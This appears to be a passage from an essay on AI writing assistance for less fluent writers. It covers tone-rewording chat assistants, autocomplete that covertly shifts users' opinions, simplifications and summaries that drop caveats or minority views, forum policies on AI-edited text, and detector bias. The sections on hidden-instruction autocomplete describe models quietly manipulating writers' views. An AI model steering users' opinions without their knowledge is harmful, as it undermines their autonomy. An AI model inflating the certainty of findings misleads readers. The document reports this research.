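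Opinions on gun laws moved slightly in the chats, but no more with the assistant than without it. Argyle and colleagues had hoped the assistant would not change opinions, since they wanted people to disagree more respectfully.

The 6-point gain is for the 44% of participants whose chats ran to full length. These people may be unusually willing to talk to an opponent. The researchers compared them with people who stayed as long without the assistant, and this comparison is fair if the assistant did not affect who stayed. The researchers found no remaining effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

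The rewordings contained more hedges and expressions of agreement than the messages they replaced, so they may also have misrepresented how firmly writers held their views. The researchers confirmed that the topics had not changed, but a reworded message can still be about background checks and make its writer sound less sure about them. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for someone trying to keep an argument civil.

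### Tests with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the gun-law experiment with a newer model. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still cites it as evidence that help with wording improves conversations without changing opinions.

The closest later test supports part of the result. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) had 711 Americans discuss a divisive topic in small groups in four three-minute rounds. Participants could change groups after each round. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o that acknowledged other members' points and looked for common ground. Others received suggestions that reinforced their own stance "even if it is divisive".

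The researchers measured how much people grouped with others who agreed with them, using the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. This correlation is near 0 when people mix at random and 1 when they talk only to those who share their view. With the conciliatory suggestions, it fell by 0.135 over the session, significantly more than without help. The stance-reinforcing suggestions had no significant effect on the correlation, though the groups' opinions grew further apart. Only 6.4% of participants changed their own stance at any point.

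Huq and colleagues also gave people the same advice as a written instruction to acknowledge others and use a cooperative tone, and found no detectable effect on how people sorted themselves. That suggests ready-made wording helps more than advice on how to write. But they ran this version in May 2026, about ten months after the others, so people were not randomly assigned to get either the instruction or the suggestions.

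Help with wording does not always improve a discussion. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, gave groups of five people one of four AI tools or none. People with a chatbot or AI-written conversation openings found one another's comments less informative and of lower quality than people without AI did. Suggested replies did best, with slightly better ratings for the replies people received. These tools helped people say something, whereas the gun-law assistant was built to help people show their partners that they had listened.

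### Autocomplete that takes a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested an assistant that finishes people's sentences. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without the assistant. When the others paused for about a second and a half, grey text appeared that continued their post, and they could accept it word by word. The text came from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society in one group and bad for society in the other.

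Afterwards, 45% of those with favourable suggestions said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Critical suggestions had an effect of similar size in the other direction. The researchers did not ask for opinions beforehand, because stating one might have made people stick to it, so they could compare groups but not see whether any individual's opinion changed.

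A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell and elsewhere, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, filled that gap. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in all, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. In the other, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with slanted suggestions from GPT-4. These participants had given their opinions weeks earlier, so the researchers could measure how much each person's views changed.

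Writers who received slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the side the suggestions favored on a five-point scale, or about 12% of the scale's range. Opinions in the control group did not shift. In the message experiments by Bai and colleagues, reading a model's persuasive text moved opinions by 2 to 4%. The comparison is rough because the topics and scales differ, but it suggests that writing with slanted suggestions can change opinions more than reading a persuasive message.

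The comparison with the static list supports this more directly, because the interactive suggestions changed opinions more than reading the same arguments beforehand did. But the act of writing may not be the whole reason. A list is easy to skim, while suggestions keep reappearing where the writer is looking, so people who saw them may have paid more attention to the arguments.

About 30% of the people shown suggestions in the testing experiment accepted none of them, and their opinions also moved towards the AI's side. These people were not randomly assigned to accept nothing, but this probably biased the result against showing a shift. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the AI accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none were probably less sympathetic to its side from the start.

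Few writers noticed the slant. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. A general notice had also failed to change what the British paragraph writers did. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to the biased suggestion.

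Ordinary autocomplete probably shifts writers' opinions less than the models in these experiments did. The researchers instructed their models to take a side, while commercial models mostly have a weaker lean, as seen in their rewrites of finished posts. In early trials, Jakesch and colleagues found that when a writer argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 began suggesting text that agreed with the writer. They had to insert another hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to prevent this. An assistant without such instructions would probably reinforce a firm opinion more often than overturn it. The 2026 experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so nobody knows whether the shift lasts.

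### How a rejected suggestion can still matter

To look for the cause, Bhat and Naaman interviewed 19 people right after they wrote with a slanted assistant, replaying a recording of each session. People described starting to form a thought, pausing, and finding a finished sentence in front of them. One said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Instead of working out what they thought, they were deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is much easier.

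Participants could agree with a suggestion even when it didn't fit what they had planned to write. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Fake news and harassment are real problems, so the participant saw no reason to reject them. The AI's suggestions determined which true points the participant considered, and this changed the balance of the post without adding any false statements.

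The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When writers saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, the odds of that topic appearing in their post were about four times higher. The odds of it appearing in text they had typed themselves were 1.65 times higher. Part of this association arises because a writer who has already begun on loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. But the experiment randomly assigned writers to the favourable or the critical assistant, and the two groups wrote about different topics.

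Williams-Ceci offers three possible causes for the shift in opinion, which may explain why it also occurs in people who accept no suggestions. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from what they have written, or find that the suggested arguments come to mind more easily afterwards. The third does not require accepting any text. The other two could also apply to someone who rejected every suggestion but then wrote about the topics they raised. Some of the people interviewed argued against the suggestions, so the average shift probably includes a few writers whose views hardened.

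Writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant's suggestions but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because they spent so long reading the suggestions.

### Wording a view and forming one

| | Gun-law chats | Slanted autocomplete |
|---|---|---|
| When the suggestion appeared | After the writer had typed a message | When the writer paused, often in mid-sentence |
| What its designers wanted to change | Tone | The side the text takes |
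| The writer's opinion | Stated just before the chat, and opposed to the partner's | Often unsettled |
| Effect on that opinion | None found | Almost half a point out of five |

The assistants differed most obviously in what they offered. The gun-law assistant did not argue for any position on guns, so it would have been surprising if it had changed anyone's views on them. Its result shows that help with tone can leave opinions unchanged, but it is not evidence that people can resist a slanted assistant.

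Already having an opinion probably matters too, but it doesn't seem to be enough to keep a writer from being swayed. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic because few people have entrenched views about it. Many people have held an opinion on the death penalty for years, yet writers' views in the later experiment still shifted across a set of topics that included it. Putting the opinion into words first may help more, as people in the gun-law chats did each time before they saw a rewording. Naaman himself turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

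Suppose the bus passenger is typing "If it is the money then maybe" and the council's comment form suggests "a reduced timetable would be a fair compromise". The passenger has not decided on a remedy and might well accept the suggestion. If they had already written "a smaller bus", the suggestion would look like a change to their proposal.

Nobody has separated these explanations, because the experiments differ in many ways at once. Researchers could give one group slanted suggestions while they write and another group slanted rewordings of finished sentences, with neutral versions of each for comparison. If the slanted rewordings moved opinions much less, writing first would protect writers from this influence. Bhat and Naaman already recommend that software finish sentences only when the writer's direction is clear, and put suggestions that could change the topic or stance in a sidebar.

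### Whether less fluent writers are more exposed

There are good reasons to expect that people who struggle to write in English are more influenced by these suggestions. The assistants offer text whenever the writer pauses, and someone searching for an English word pauses often. Composing a sentence also takes that person more effort, so accepting a suggested one saves more. Polished prose may impress them more too. One person interviewed took the "perfectly constructed" sentences as a sign that their author had researched the subject, and later accepted suggestions without reading them to the end. One of the people who resisted most was a trained writer, who typed quickly to keep suggestions from appearing.

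On the other hand, a less fluent writer may be quite sure of their opinion, as the bus passenger is about the evening service.

No study seems to have tested whether suggestions shift the opinions of less fluent writers more than those of fluent ones. The nearest evidence is about how readily people accept suggestions. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Indians accepted 25% of suggestions and Americans 19%, a difference that *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) treats as cultural. Most of the Indian participants had degrees, so the difference is weak evidence about fluency. Møller and colleagues found no significant differences by education in how their tools worked, but they warn that their groups were probably too small to show any.

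In the 2023 experiment, people who finished in under 160 seconds wrote posts that leaned further towards the AI's side than those who took four to six minutes. Writing speed is hard to interpret, though, because quick writers may be fluent, or they may be in a hurry and accepting whatever the AI suggests.

Anyone could start on this question now, because Jakesch and colleagues published their data, including each participant's level of education and a record of what they typed. A proper test would first measure people's fluency, by having them write a short paragraph without help, and record their opinions on several issues. Some weeks later, researchers would randomly assign some of them to write with a slanted assistant. The researchers could then see whether the people with the weakest paragraphs changed their opinions most, and whether writing rough notes first, in any language, reduced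 the change.

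## Simplified texts and summaries of arguments

People need to understand a council's plan before they can object to it, and those who find writing hard often find official documents hard to read too. A chatbot can summarise such a document or simplify it, ideally without losing any content. Readers seem to learn more from simplified texts, at least when the original is full of jargon. But models tend to drop the words that limit a claim, and a reader who sees only the new version can't tell that they are missing.

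### Google's trial of simplified texts

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) collected 31 short passages on subjects from housing contracts to lung disease and had Gemini, Google's model, rewrite each one in plainer English. 4,563 adults read passages on a subject in which they had no training and answered two multiple-choice questions about each passage. The study randomly assigned participants to see the originals, the rewrites or both, and to answer with or without being able to look back at the passage.

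Among people who could look back at the text, those given the originals answered 44.3% of the questions correctly and those given the simplified versions answered 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). People who couldn't look back scored up to about 9 points lower with either version, but simplification helped them about as much. Readers of the simplified versions also rated the task 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale.

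| Subject | Gain in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical research papers | 14.6 |
| Finance | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computing | 3.8 |
| Law | 3.5 |

If each of the six subjects counts in proportion to its number of participants, an overall gain of 3.9 points means that scores in two of them, biology and literature, fell by about 2 points on average. That fall could easily be due to chance, but so could some of the smaller gains that Guidroz and colleagues call significant. The margin of error for the medical papers was about 6 points either way, and the other subjects had similar numbers of participants. Without the medical papers, the overall gain would be slightly under 2 points.

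The medical passages probably had the most unfamiliar words. The question that improved most, by 38 points, was about a disease that combines emphysema and fibrosis. The rewrite split up a long sentence and explained that emphysema damages the air sacs in the lungs and that fibrosis is scarring. Simplification generally helped most on the questions that few people could answer from the original. Part of that pattern is statistical, because a question that scores unusually low by chance tends to score higher with a different group of readers.

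The trial provides little evidence about the people who need simplification most. The researchers excluded anyone who did not use English as a main language, and two-thirds of the participants said they were extremely confident with complex written English. Participants still got fewer than half the questions right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. Guidroz and colleagues suspect that paid survey-takers hurried. None of the six subjects was public argument, where the reader has to work out both the facts and how strongly the author holds a view.

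### How the software checked for lost content

A model asked to simplify a text can leave out the hard parts. To prevent this, Guidroz and colleagues built a loop that checked for lost content and improved Gemini's prompt.

In each round, Gemini rewrote a set of 123 short passages, averaging 62 words. A second model rated how readable each rewrite was, from 1 to 10. A third broke the original into separate claims and looked for each one in the rewrite. It noted claims that were missing or had changed meaning, and anything in the rewrite that had no source in the original. Each error had a weight, for example 1 for a lost detail, 2 for a missing claim or a lost nuance, and 4 for a falsehood. The instruction's score was

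average readability − average weighted errors / 10

Another model then used the results to propose a better instruction. The researchers stopped after 824 rounds, when the scores had levelled off, and chose the final instruction by hand from the best ones.

The division by 10 gives errors little weight. A missing claim lowers the score by 0.2 points, so a rewrite that gained one point in readability could lose five claims with no drop in its score. In a passage of 62 words, five claims could be most of the content. The published rewrites are longer than the originals because they define terms, and they don't seem to have been stripped of content. But the loop would have accepted substantial losses if they made a passage easier to read.

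Everyone who ran the study worked at Google, and Google's models did the rewriting and the checking. The company launched the system as a feature of its iPhone app on the same day in May 2025 that it announced the results (Ardila and Kakarmath, 2025, *Making complex text understandable*). The researchers took one important precaution by writing the questions without seeing the rewrites, so they could not favour whatever the model had kept.

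### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

*Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in South Korea with 500 people each. Digital therapeutics are programs that treat a health condition, in this case insomnia or nicotine dependence. Participants had at least mild insomnia symptoms or smoked at least five cigarettes a day. Half read the manufacturer's explanation of the product, and the other half read a version that GPT-4o had simplified and three psychiatrists had checked.

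Participants rated how well they understood the product, on a scale from 0 to 4, before and after reading. In the insomnia trial, the rating rose from 1.29 to 1.61 with the simplified text and from 1.34 to 1.38 with the original. The nicotine trial had similar results. Participants also rated the simplified texts easier and clearer.

People rated how well they thought they understood, but nobody answered questions about the product. The ratings also stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Some of the gain may come from layout, because the simplified versions had clearer paragraphs and emphasis while the originals were plain text.

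Google's trial measured both actual and perceived understanding, and found that perceived understanding can rise when actual understanding does not. Readers of simplified texts were more confident in their answers in biology and literature, the two subjects in which their scores had apparently not improved. Someone who wrongly believes they have understood a council's plan has no reason to ask about it.

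### Summaries that claim more than the source

Because a summary leaves things out, it can misrepresent its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they came from. They checked whether the summaries broadened conclusions by turning a finding about particular people into a claim about a whole category, a past-tense result into a present-tense one, or a description into a recommendation.

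One abstract they used concerned dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The summary by Llama 3.3, a Meta model, turned its conclusion into a general claim.

| In the abstract's conclusion | In the model's summary |
|---|---|
| The drug "was superior to placebo" | It "is an effective and safe treatment option" |
| At a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg | No dose |
| Over 26 weeks | No time limit |
| No effect on body mass index | Not mentioned |
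| In young people with type 2 diabetes | The same |

Most of the remaining words are accurate, and the summary keeps the age group. But a parent who reads it would not know that the result covers only six months, and would think the conclusion included a finding that the drug is safe, when it did not address safety.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). People often report this as "nearly five times as likely", which overstates the difference. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 76% of the models' summaries would have.

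Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to state broad conclusions. Across all the models, a prompt telling them not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. The percentages below are for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
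| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to someone being told not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. Or the word "accuracy" may have led the models to state findings more firmly, as textbooks do.

The measure is strict because it depends on how a sentence is worded, not on whether the broader claim is true. For example, it counts a DeepSeek summary as broader than the abstract for saying that a study "concluded that bariatric surgery is associated with" less cancer, where the abstract had "was associated". Few readers would feel misled by that change. Scientists also generalise, and 54% of the 200 original abstracts had a broad conclusion.

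*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) later tested how such changes affect readers by showing 432 people one-sentence findings in different forms. People thought a finding applied more widely when it was in the bare present tense ("statins reduce the risk") than in the past tense, though the difference was a modest 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted the present-tense claims more narrowly than people without a graduate degree did, so an expert who writes one may intend a narrower claim than the public understands.

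Findings worded in the past tense were also slightly more credible than those in the bare present tense, which suggests that careful wording need not sound weak. When Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a typical result, 64% of people chose "This study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare present tense. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare present tense 52% of the time, with the explanation that hedging "can dilute the message".

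### Newer models

The models in the 2025 study are now old, but newer models have the same problem. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite single sentences and another model judge which version sounded more certain. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, but a small Qwen model's paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause.

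When the larger models rewrote scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed how certain the finding sounded in 56% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70% and GPT-5.4 in 46%. Claude and Gemini mostly made the findings sound more certain, while GPT-5.4 made them sound less certain about twice as often as more certain. Changes were less common when five mostly smaller models simplified radiology sentences for patients, at 13% to 27%.

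People often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain, so some readers probably wouldn't notice many of these changes. But small changes can add up. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences once, 20% came out more certain than the original, and after it had paraphrased its own output five times, 40% did.

Changes in certainty in news rewrites fell from 64% to 42% when the models were told to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty. The remaining changes were about as likely to lower certainty as to raise it. There is conflicting advice on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee got fewer broad conclusions by setting it to zero, but Belem and colleagues found that this made changes in certainty more common.

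Many people now ask language models for reports that draw on dozens of web pages, and the same thing happens there. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted the main conclusions from such reports and compared each one with all the documents the report cited. One program collected evidence for the conclusion, and another collected evidence that contradicted or limited it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1, which matches the evidence, to 5. The paper treats scores of 3 or more as materially overstated.

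Depending on the question set, 85% to 93% of conclusions from Gemini Deep Research scored 3 or more. The figure was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 23% to 32% for the two versions of GPT-5.6. The true shares may be lower, because a human judge who scored a sample agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more. Claude models had the best record in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, so a model that summarises one abstract well may not combine many documents as well.

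Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited and GPT-5.6 Luna 19%, and otherwise they relied on search snippets. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for Luna. Documents or instructions alone helped much less, probably because a model can't report a limitation it hasn't read and often leaves out limitations unless asked for them. This suggests that someone who wants a summary of a council's plan would do better to paste in the whole plan and ask what conditions apply to each proposal.

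### How a text can be easier to understand and less accurate

Readers in Google's study did better on comprehension questions after reading rewritten texts, even though rewritten texts often lose the limits on a claim. This is possible because a comprehension test covers only a few facts, usually the main ones. If the rewrite keeps those facts and explains them better, scores rise even if other details are lost. The questions came from the originals, so a missing answer would have lowered the score. But with two questions per passage, most details were not tested, and a question about what happens to the lungs doesn't test whether the reader knows how sure the researchers were.

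The passage that produced the 38-point gain is an example. The original calls the disease "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often. The simplified version says it is "becoming more common", which is a different claim and may be false. Readers of the simplified version were much better at saying what the disease does, but they also came away with a mistake that the original would not have given them.

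Suppose a council's notice says that it may withdraw evening buses in April if fewer than ten passengers a night use them during a trial. A simplified version might say that the council will stop them in April because few people use them. Someone who struggled with the original could now pass a test on which buses are at risk and when. But they would not know that the decision is still open, or that getting neighbours to ride the bus during the trial could save the service.

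Readers who see only a simplified text can't tell that a condition has been dropped, so asking them whether the text is clear will not uncover the loss. The reversed sentence in the self-driving essay was equally hard to notice, but its writer knew what it should have said. The best protection is probably to keep the original next to the simplified version, as Google's app feature does. Readers can then use the simplified version to find the sentence that matters most to them and check it against the original.

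### Summaries of what a group thinks

When a council asks for comments on a plan, its members will probably read a summary rather than the replies themselves. A language model can write that summary in seconds, but it may leave out or distort people's opinions, especially those that few people share.

The best-known experiment used the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about the conditions for reaching agreement through discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. The system ran on Chinchilla, a now very old model.

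Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), one model used these opinions to draft 16 possible group statements, and another predicted how each group member would rank them. A voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote then picked a winner. The system did this four times, and the members themselves ranked the four winners. They then wrote criticisms of the top statement, which the system used to produce revised statements for another vote.

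In one test, 75 groups compared the system's first statements with those of a human mediator, a participant who had some training and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred. People preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions.

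The evidence on minority views is mixed. Outside raters found no significant difference in whether the system's statements and the human mediators' statements included the minority view, but they thought the system's captured the majority view better. Support for the majority position grew during the process, so some of the new agreement probably came from people in the minority changing their minds. However, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. Tessler and colleagues measured this with embeddings, which are poor at telling stances apart, so the weights are approximate.

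*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries with many more opinions per question and found that they represented minority views less well. It used 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, summarised sets of 10, 20, 30 or more opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a question and then rated a summary, for example on how well it represented them. The researchers trained a small program on these ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary, and used it to test 18 models.

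The summaries consistently under-represented minority stances. The trained program's scores are a rough guide, since they correlated with people's own ratings at only about 0.48, though the ordinary language models the researchers tried as judges did much worse. The summaries also changed with the order in which the model received the opinions, which should make no difference. These findings are a year old, but *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, published in September 2026, still treats both problems as unsolved.

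An average score can hide this kind of loss. In an invented example, 270 of 300 comments oppose a bus cut and 30 support it. A summary that reflects 90% of the opposing comments but only 30% of the supporting ones still reflects 84% overall. A council should check the summary against each side separately. Because the order of the comments can also affect the summary, the council could have the model summarise them several times in shuffled order and look at any point that appears in only some versions.

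The two results probably differ because the Habermas Machine was used with smaller groups, whose members could criticize its statement. In a group of five, a single dissenter supplies a fifth of the text that the model reads, whereas a model can easily leave out one comment among 300. Minority opinions gained weight only after the Habermas Machine had received the criticisms. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a round of criticism to the larger test.

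Some critics think that even a fair statement of common ground is the wrong goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that designing a discussion to reach consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas himself understood it. Such critics commonly argue that approval is not enough, and that participants must be able to trace how a summary has used their words and to contest it.

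The bus passenger writes that the council broke its promise about the Sunday service, a point that perhaps nobody else will make. Most of the people who write in are on the passenger's side, so a summary could represent both sides in proportion and still omit this point. The passenger would notice the omission at once, but only if the council sent commenters the summary before its members voted.

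## Rules on AI-polished writing for forums and for models

A council has to accept whatever its residents send, but an online forum can reject a comment because of how someone wrote it. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the polished version of the bus passenger's comment would break a rule about AI, though the original would not. The polished version also fits poorly with the rules model developers have published on how a model should interpret a user's request.

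### What three sites allow

The Hacker News guidelines read: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." The rule dates from 11 March 2026, according to the news aggregator AIToolly (2026). It bans comments that a model corrected as well as those it wrote, with no exception for grammar, translation or disability. The site had never allowed generated comments, but Daniel Gackle, who moderates it as dang, had been reluctant to put that in the guidelines. He thought it arguably followed from the existing ones, and that the area was still fuzzy and changing fast.

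LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, relies more on disclosure. Its earlier rules, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, let established members use AI as a writing or research assistant but not submit unedited or lightly edited model text. The newer policy, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, has authors label text that a model substantially wrote, and members have taken this to include drafts that the author then edited. First-time writers may not submit any AI text. Newcomers who find writing hard therefore face the strictest rule when a rejection is most likely to drive them away.

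English Wikipedia bars editors from using language models to "generate or rewrite article content". Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes two exceptions. Editors may have a model suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after review, provided the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from another language. However, heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that editors are expected to know that language well, so this exception is little use to people who need software because they don't know the language.

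Wikipedia editors voted 40 to 2 for the guideline, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*. The rule it replaced was four months old and, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted it, covered only articles that a model generated from scratch. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that many had regarded the old rule as a placeholder.

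| Site | Text a model generated | Text a model edited | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News comments | Barred | Barred | None |
| LessWrong posts | Allowed with a label | Label needed if the model did much of the writing | None for first-time writers, who may use no AI text |
| English Wikipedia articles | Barred | Rewriting barred | Basic copyedits of one's own text; translation |

Unlike the other two rules, Wikipedia's guards against sentences that the cited source doesn't support, since an encyclopedia article is not supposed to express its author's opinion. The guideline warns that models "can go beyond what you ask of them" and change the meaning, as happened in the grammar edits of the self-driving essays. For talk pages, where editors argue with one another, a separate guideline in 2025 let editors strike out comments that a model had obviously generated, but not ones it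 had only refined. That is nearly the opposite of the Hacker News rule, and it suits less fluent writers much better.

### Three premises and the less fluent writer's reply

Arguments for restricting AI text on a forum usually start from the idea that people who post a comment vouch for it as their own thinking. The philosopher Richard Moran argued in 2005 that telling someone something is a kind of assurance. The speaker takes responsibility for its truth, and the listener relies on the speaker as well as on the evidence. Willison (2026) has a personal rule based on a similar idea. He writes everything on his blog that expresses an opinion or says "I", and uses models only to proofread it. When a model drafts documentation for his software, he removes statements such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the model made up the reason. A model also made up the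 "many essential workers" in the polished bus comment.

A less fluent writer can reply that people often vouch for words they didn't choose. Witnesses sign statements that a police officer typed, and tenants sign letters that an adviser drafted. They have to understand the text and stand by it, but they don't have to write it themselves. A less fluent writer, though, may not understand the text well enough to vouch for it. Several of the second-language writers Kim and Kim interviewed could not judge a paraphrase's tone, and nobody can honestly vouch for a sentence they can't judge.

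That rejoinder counts against rewrites that the writer can't check, but much less against a correction of three verbs. It supports a duty to check, which LessWrong's earlier policy included. The policy suggested that writers spend at least a minute on every 50 words and leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, by the essayist Gwern, proposes a tougher condition, that a human must improve AI-written or AI-edited text before posting it, unless the post presents it as a sample of AI writing. If improving means improving the prose, this excludes the people who needed help with the prose. But the bus passenger could easily improve the polished comment by putting the broken promise about Sundays back in.

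Another premise is that polish hides how much thought went into a comment. Rough prose at least shows readers where an argument is unfinished, and in Galdin and Silbert's study of job letters, good writing quickly stopped being informative once anyone could have it. Less fluent writers can reply that polish was never a fair signal of thought, because prose also reflects schooling and first language.

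An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Half of a forum's comments are thoughtful, and one reader reads only the clearly written ones. Fluent writers write 80% of their thoughtful comments clearly and 30% of their thoughtless ones, so 73% of the comments the reader sees from them are thoughtful (80 out of 110). Less fluent writers write only 20% of their thoughtful comments clearly, so the reader misses four in five of those. If everyone polishes, every comment is clear, and only 50% of the comments the reader sees from fluent writers are thoughtful, down from 73%. But thoughtful comments by less fluent writers are now as likely to be read as anyone else's. Readers and fluent writers lose, and the less fluent writers who were being skipped gain.

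One commenter on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, who relies on Claude to turn their thoughts into "normal speak", compared two of their comments under the same post. The one written with Claude had 13 upvotes and the unaided one had 1. Two comments are very weak evidence, and they may have differed in substance. The commenter also estimated that Claude was 40–50% of their thinking process, so it is hard to tell whether readers liked the commenter's ideas or Claude's.

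Defenders of restriction can add that readers may come to rely instead on familiar names, as employers on Freelancer.com did on past ratings, which would leave less fluent newcomers no better off than before. This objection is serious, but it applies when nearly everyone polishes their writing, and a ban that only honest people obey won't prevent that.

The remaining premise is that readers' time is scarce. The person who asked on Hacker News *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden* complained that long generated texts "just get in the way" of reading what real people wrote. A less fluent writer can fairly reply that a corrected comment is quicker to read than a garbled one. But a comment that takes ten seconds to produce may take a minute to read, and if thousands of people post such comments, the thoughtful ones become hard to find. A forum could limit the length of comments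 or the number each person posts per day, which would save readers' time without anyone having to find out how a comment was written.

None of these premises justifies refusing a comment that a person wrote in full and a model then corrected. A better, practical argument for the Hacker News rule is that moderators can't see the draft, so they can't tell a corrected comment from one a model invented, and anyone could use an exception for editing as an excuse. Forums that don't make the exception could at least ask more of readers. Another Hacker News guideline asks members to respond to the "strongest plausible interpretation" of what someone says. If members followed it, the passenger's own comment would get a fair hearing without polishing.

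### What enforcement costs

Any ban depends on somebody recognising AI text, and the best-known study of detection errors concerns second-language writers. In 2023 Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors nearly always classified the American essays correctly, but on average they labelled 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

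The main cause of these false accusations was perplexity, a measure that many detectors of the time used. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a language model gives each word, based on the words before it. A text whose words typically had a one-in-20 chance has a perplexity of 20. Models choose likely words, so their text scores low, but so does text by people with a limited English vocabulary, who also choose common words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share that detectors flagged fell to 11.6%, so a second-language writer could avoid a false accusation by having AI revise the text.

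The sample was small and the detectors are now old. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, tested several newer detectors on human passages and model-written counterparts. When Pangram, a commercial detector, was set to wrongly flag at most one human passage in 200, it still caught nearly all the generated ones. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer found the same year that five people who often used ChatGPT for writing could also tell human articles from generated ones, misjudging only one of 300 by majority vote.

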